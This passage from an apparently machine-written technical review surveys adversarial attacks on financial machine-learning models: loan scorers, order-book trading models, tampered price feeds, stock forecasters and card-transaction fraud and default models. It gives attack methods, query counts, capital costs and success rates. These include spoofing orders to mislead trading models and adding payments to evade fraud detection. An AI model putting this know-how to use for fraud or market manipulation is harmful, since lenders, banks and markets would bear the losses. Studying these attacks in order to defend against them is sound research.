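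CAA with full access to the model reduced these two models' accuracy on Lending Club defaulters to 8.5% and 10.2%, compared with 52.6% for STG. Replacing some of the supplied loans with attacked versions raised one model's robust accuracy from 9.9% to as much as 41.2%.

An attacker with a sample of labelled loans can use a foundation model as a substitute for the lender's model and run gradient-based attacks on the substitute. Djilani and colleagues found that the resulting records often worked against random forests and boosted trees too, and to a lesser extent against other neural networks. Some of these attacks were stronger than those built on a conventional substitute.

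### When every trial is an application

An attacker targeting a lender's live scorer is limited mainly by the number of submissions. MOEVA's 10,000 evaluations take little time on the attacker's own computer, but on the live scorer they would require 10,000 loan applications. Each application takes effort, leaves a trace, and gives the lender another chance to notice a series of nearly identical records.

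| Attack | What the lender has to return | Submissions per record |
|---|---|---|
| MOEVA | A probability | About 10,000 |
| Greedy search by price | A score | Thousands |
| Decision-only attack | Approve or refuse | Probably hundreds |
| Attack on a substitute model | Nothing before the final application | 1 |

This reverses much of the earlier ranking. Gradient attacks become useful again because the attacker can run them on a substitute model for as long as needed and then submit a single record. That record should lie well past the substitute's decision boundary, which favours a fixed-budget attack or a Carlini-Wagner attack with a high confidence setting.

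A lender can make repeated trials harder by linking applications from the same person and returning as little information as possible. A risk-based interest rate, for instance, reveals much more than a refusal.

Kireev and colleagues' calculation could include the cost of failed attempts. If a bank blocks the card after every declined payment, a fraudster who needs ten $20 cards to get one transaction accepted has spent $200, the value of the purchase in the earlier example.

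## How do the attacks compare on trading and payment-sequence models?

A trading model reads prices as they arrive, whereas a loan application is complete before the attacker alters it. An attacker targeting a trading model must therefore act without knowing later prices, and usually cannot change earlier ones. Unless the attacker can tamper with the data feed, every change also requires a real order or payment.

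### Misleading a model with orders

*Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2020) reports the main experiments on trading models. The attacked models read an order book, the public list of offers to buy and sell a stock. They averaged the ten best buy prices and ten best sell prices, weighting each by the number of shares at that price. If traders offer to buy 1,000 shares at $8.99 and to sell 1,000 at $9.01, the average is $9.00. An attacker who offers to sell another 100 shares at $9.01 raises it to about $9.0005.

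The researchers count this order's face value of $901 as the capital required. The order's cost is the change in the value of the attacker's cash and shares, which is zero if nobody accepts the offer and the price stays the same.

Each model read one minute of these averages (6,000 numbers) and predicted whether the average would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds. The attack used a simulated market in which an order stays in the book until a trade occurs at its price. Because the simulation is differentiable, the attacker can compute how each order affects the model's loss. The attack took up to 200 gradient steps and rounded the orders to whole shares. It stopped when the prediction became wrong or the orders exceeded $100,000.

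The table shows accuracy in percent. Guessing would give 33.3%.

| Stock | Model | No attack | Random orders | Gradient attack | Average capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Linear | 34.7 | 34.4 | 16.7 | $26,808 |
| Ford | Feedforward network | 36.6 | 33.1 | 7.2 | $24,055 |
| Ford | LSTM | 36.4 | 35.5 | 21.8 | $10,340 |
| Nvidia | Linear | 34.2 | 37.5 | 29.0 | $53,805 |
| Nvidia | Feedforward network | 35.7 | 34.4 | 27.6 | $49,556 |
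| Nvidia | LSTM | 37.1 | 35.9 | 35.6 | $5,327 |

The random orders had budgets of over $2 million but did little damage. The gradient attack on Ford stock cost under $1 on average, excluding fees, and its orders made up at most 0.4% of the shares in the order book. Nvidia was harder to attack because its shares cost about 20 times as much and traded less, so each added share changed the average by a larger amount.

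The simulation replays recorded data, so other traders never react to the attacker's orders. On a real exchange, they might accept an offer that the attacker hoped to cancel. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) models a manipulator on cryptocurrency exchanges who compares the expected cost of placing a misleading order with that of doing nothing. Placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, known as spoofing, is illegal in the United States.

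### Why a faster computer would not be enough

Goldblum and colleagues point out that nobody could carry out this gradient attack on a live market. It uses data from the end of the minute to choose orders for the beginning, and it needs the correct label, which depends on prices ten seconds later.

Suppose an order placed now will mislead the model only if the market rises during the next minute. An attacker working from recorded data already knows whether it rose. A live attacker who knows only that the market rises 60% of the time will succeed 60% of the time, however fast the attack runs.

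Computing time is a separate limit, because the order book in these experiments has a new snapshot every hundredth of a second. If one pass through the model takes a millisecond, FGSM's two passes would finish before the next snapshot. An attack with 200 steps would take 0.4 seconds, during which 40 new snapshots would arrive. The 400,000 passes in Carlini and Wagner's own tests would take nearly seven minutes.

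The alternative is to prepare a universal perturbation, one that works on many inputs. Goldblum and colleagues computed a fixed schedule of orders from recorded data, using 200 batches of 50 one-minute samples and five gradient steps per sample. That takes about 100,000 passes through the model beforehand, but the attacker can then follow the schedule without running the model again.

The next table shows the share of correct predictions on Ford that each attack changed to wrong ones. The figures for the first attack follow from the drops in accuracy above.

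| Model attacked | Orders computed for each input | Prepared on the feedforward network | Prepared on the linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 52% | 12% | 10% |
| Feedforward network | 80% | 36% | 24% |
| LSTM | 40% | 40% | 31% |

The prepared attacks had to produce one chosen prediction, which is harder than producing any wrong one, and they used more of the order book, about 1% of its shares. Orders prepared on a different network still fooled the LSTM as often as orders computed for each input from the LSTM's own gradients. Goldblum and colleagues take this as a sign of gradient masking.

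### A reusable change to the price feed

Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2020), in *Taking Over the Stock Market*, considered an attacker, such as a dishonest broker, who controls the data feed. The attacker changes the reported prices without placing any orders, but must act before knowing what the market will do.

The models read 25 minutes of prices and predicted whether a stock would rise or fall over the next five. The attack computed a single perturbation from 120 samples taken over three trading days. It went through the samples in batches. Whenever too few predictions in a batch had changed to "rise", it used the basic iterative method to find a small addition to the perturbation that changed more of them. After each addition, it projected the perturbation back into an L2 budget.

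The researchers then tested the perturbation on the following six weeks. They balanced the test data between rises and falls.

| Share price | Average change | Predicted "rise" under attack | Predictions changed by attack | Predictions changed by random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About $1,100 | $0.27 | 91% | 41% | 16% |
| About $545 | $0.15 | 90% | 40% | 16% |
| About $141 | $0.04 | 94% | 44% | 18% |

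The paper calls the last two columns misclassification rates. But the models were wrong about a third of the time without an attack, so the lower figures for noise must count changed predictions. On that reading, the models already predicted a rise about half the time, and the attack changed most of the other predictions. Random noise of the same size changed predictions in both directions, so the share of "rise" predictions moved by at most two percentage points on average.

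The perturbation gradually became less effective over the six weeks. It was least effective in the fifth, when the market fell sharply, so a prepared attack may fail when conditions differ from those in its training data. It changed the predictions of other networks almost as often as those of the network it was prepared on. All three networks used the same preprocessing, which probably helped the perturbation transfer.

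Nehemya and colleagues suggest that traders compare prices from several brokers. This would expose a tampered feed, but it would not stop an attacker who places real orders, because every broker would report those.

### Do repeated steps help against price forecasters?

The one-step attack FGSM was enough to damage an early stock-price network. Gallagher, Pitropakis and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating machine learning attacks on financial time series models*, trained the network to recommend buying or selling from 30 days of Google share prices. With a perturbation budget of about $4.54, the average daily price change, FGSM raised the loss from 4.95 to 18.72.

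They also tried an attack that changes only one of the 30 days. It tests a change to each day and keeps the most damaging one, which takes about 30 extra forward passes. It reduced simulated trading profit by about half as much as FGSM did, even though its budget of $10.42 was more than twice as large.

Both attacks would be hard to carry out by trading. The network's inputs are daily price differences, so changing one difference without changing the others would require shifting every later price. Gallagher and colleagues also note that other investors might push the price back.

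More recent results show a clear advantage for repeated steps. In *Targeted Manipulation*, Luszczynski (2025) attacked a network that forecasts S&P 500 stocks 20 days ahead. Each attack could change a daily price by up to 2% of the stock's median price.

| Attack | Average forecast error | Slope between endpoints | Slope of the overall trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.15 | 0.034 | 0.022 |
| FGSM | 2.57 | 0.032 | 0.023 |
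| Basic iterative method | 3.38 | 0.035 | 0.024 |
| Iterative, aimed at raising the endpoint slope | 2.26 | 0.068 | 0.028 |
| Iterative, aimed at raising the trend | 2.49 | 0.054 | 0.050 |

The basic iterative method increased forecast error almost three times as much as FGSM did, and adding momentum made no difference. Neither FGSM nor the basic iterative method changed the forecast's slope much. The attacks aimed at the slope doubled it while causing less error than FGSM. An attacker who wants a stock to look as if it is rising would prefer these attacks, so forecast error alone is a poor measure of the threat.

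These attacks altered 300 days of prices at once, using data from later days to choose the changes to earlier ones. FGSM and the basic method also needed the true prices to calculate the error. The slope attacks did not, because they depend only on the forecast and the direction the attacker wants.

Forecasters are also difficult to attack because their input windows overlap. Today's price is the last entry in today's window and the second-to-last in tomorrow's, so an attack computed separately for each window may assign it two different values. The reusable perturbation for the price feed could have this problem too if the model makes a new prediction every minute.

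In *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, Su, Bao and Zhang (2026) required each moment to have the same perturbation value in every overlapping window that contains it. Their data cover electricity and road traffic rather than finance, but windows of share prices overlap in the same way. For the standard attacks, they computed a perturbation for every window and randomly chose one of the resulting values for each moment. Their own method adds up the gradients from all the windows that contain a moment and takes ten steps with momentum. The table shows the average percentage increase in squared forecast error over four models.

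| Data | FGSM | Basic iterative method | PGD | Shared gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity transformers | 6.1 | 6.3 | 4.6 | 10.9 |
| Electricity use | 8.0 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 25.7 |
| Road traffic | 3.1 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 9.5 |

Repeated steps barely helped when the attack then mixed values from different windows. They did help on the stock forecaster, where the attack optimised a single altered price series from the start. PGD did worst, probably because it took too few steps to make up for its random start, as in TabAttackBench.

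The shared-gradient method takes about as much computation as PGD, but it can't work on live data. To choose a change for one moment, it needs windows that end after that moment and the true values the model is meant to forecast.

An optimiser can do better still when time allows. *Fre-CW* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adapts the Carlini-Wagner attack to forecasts of electricity and weather data. A forecast has no decision boundary, so the attack replaces the misclassification term with the distance between the forecast and a target chosen by the attacker. It also limits the size of the perturbation, which makes it a fixed-budget attack.

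On one electricity dataset, the average distance between the forecast and the attacker's target was 0.358 before the attack. Against a linear forecaster, FGSM reduced it to 0.282, PGD to 0.267 and the adapted Carlini-Wagner attack, with up to 100 iterations, to 0.239. FGSM is not optimal here even though the model is linear, because the attacker wants 96 forecast values to match a target and a full-sized step can push some of them past it. The target was set 10% above the true future values, so this test also used information that an attacker would not have at the time of the forecast.

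### Adding payments to a customer's history

Banks also use sequence models to predict defaults and detect fraud from card payments. A customer cannot change past payments but can make new ones. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records* (Fursov, Morozov and colleagues, 2021) compares attacks that replace existing payments and attacks that add payments at the end of the sequence.

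Merchant types are discrete, so an attack cannot change a pharmacy into a bookshop gradually by following a gradient. The model represents each merchant type as a list of numbers, so the attack takes an FGSM step from the current type's list and then picks the real type whose list is closest to the result. An alternative, labelled "sampling" in the table, uses a language model trained on payment histories to generate plausible payments and keeps the most damaging one.

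The table shows results for a model that predicts loan defaults from an average of 268 payments. The substitute model learned from separate data.

| Attack | Payments changed or added | Predictions changed, using a substitute | Predictions changed, full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace payments, FGSM | 8.4 | 33% | 98% |
| Replace payments, sampling | 5.7 | 22% | 21% |
| Add payments, FGSM | 6 | 56% | 86% |
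| Add payments, sampling | 6 | 27% | 20% |

Gradients helped most when the attacker had full access to the model. With a substitute model, adding six payments worked better than replacing more than eight, possibly because the model gives more weight to recent payments. The sampling attacks gained nothing from full access, which is surprising because they could then rank proposals using the real model.

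The added payments can be small. On another dataset, where the model predicted customers' ages, one extra payment changed between 80% and 99% of predictions. This share had no clear relation to the limit on the payment's amount, and the type of merchant mattered more.

This attacker also has more time for a slow search, because they know the account's history and decide when to make the next payment. Fursov and colleagues found that a greedy search through possible payments performed about as well as their faster attacks.

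However, detectors trained on examples of each attack identified added payments with 97% to 100% accuracy across four datasets. Accuracy was only 42% to 66% for payments replaced by sampling, where guessing would give 50%, but a real customer could not make those replacements. The survey *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026) reports that research on both price series and transactions lacks effective defences. These detectors are a partial exception, though an attacker who knew about them could try to evade them too.

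Gradient attacks can also be less profitable than slower methods. In *AdvBench*, Biarese adapted FGSM, an iterative attack and other methods to bank fraud detectors that compare each payment with the customer's earlier ones. Gradient attacks yielded far less stolen money than attacks that used only a model's output, except when the attacker knew everything about the detector. Biarese attributes the gap to the gradient attacks' less accurate substitute models.

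The detectors were retrained every two weeks, which could make a prepared attack out of date. But any fraud they had missed entered the new training data labelled as legitimate, so retraining could also make later fraud harder to detect.
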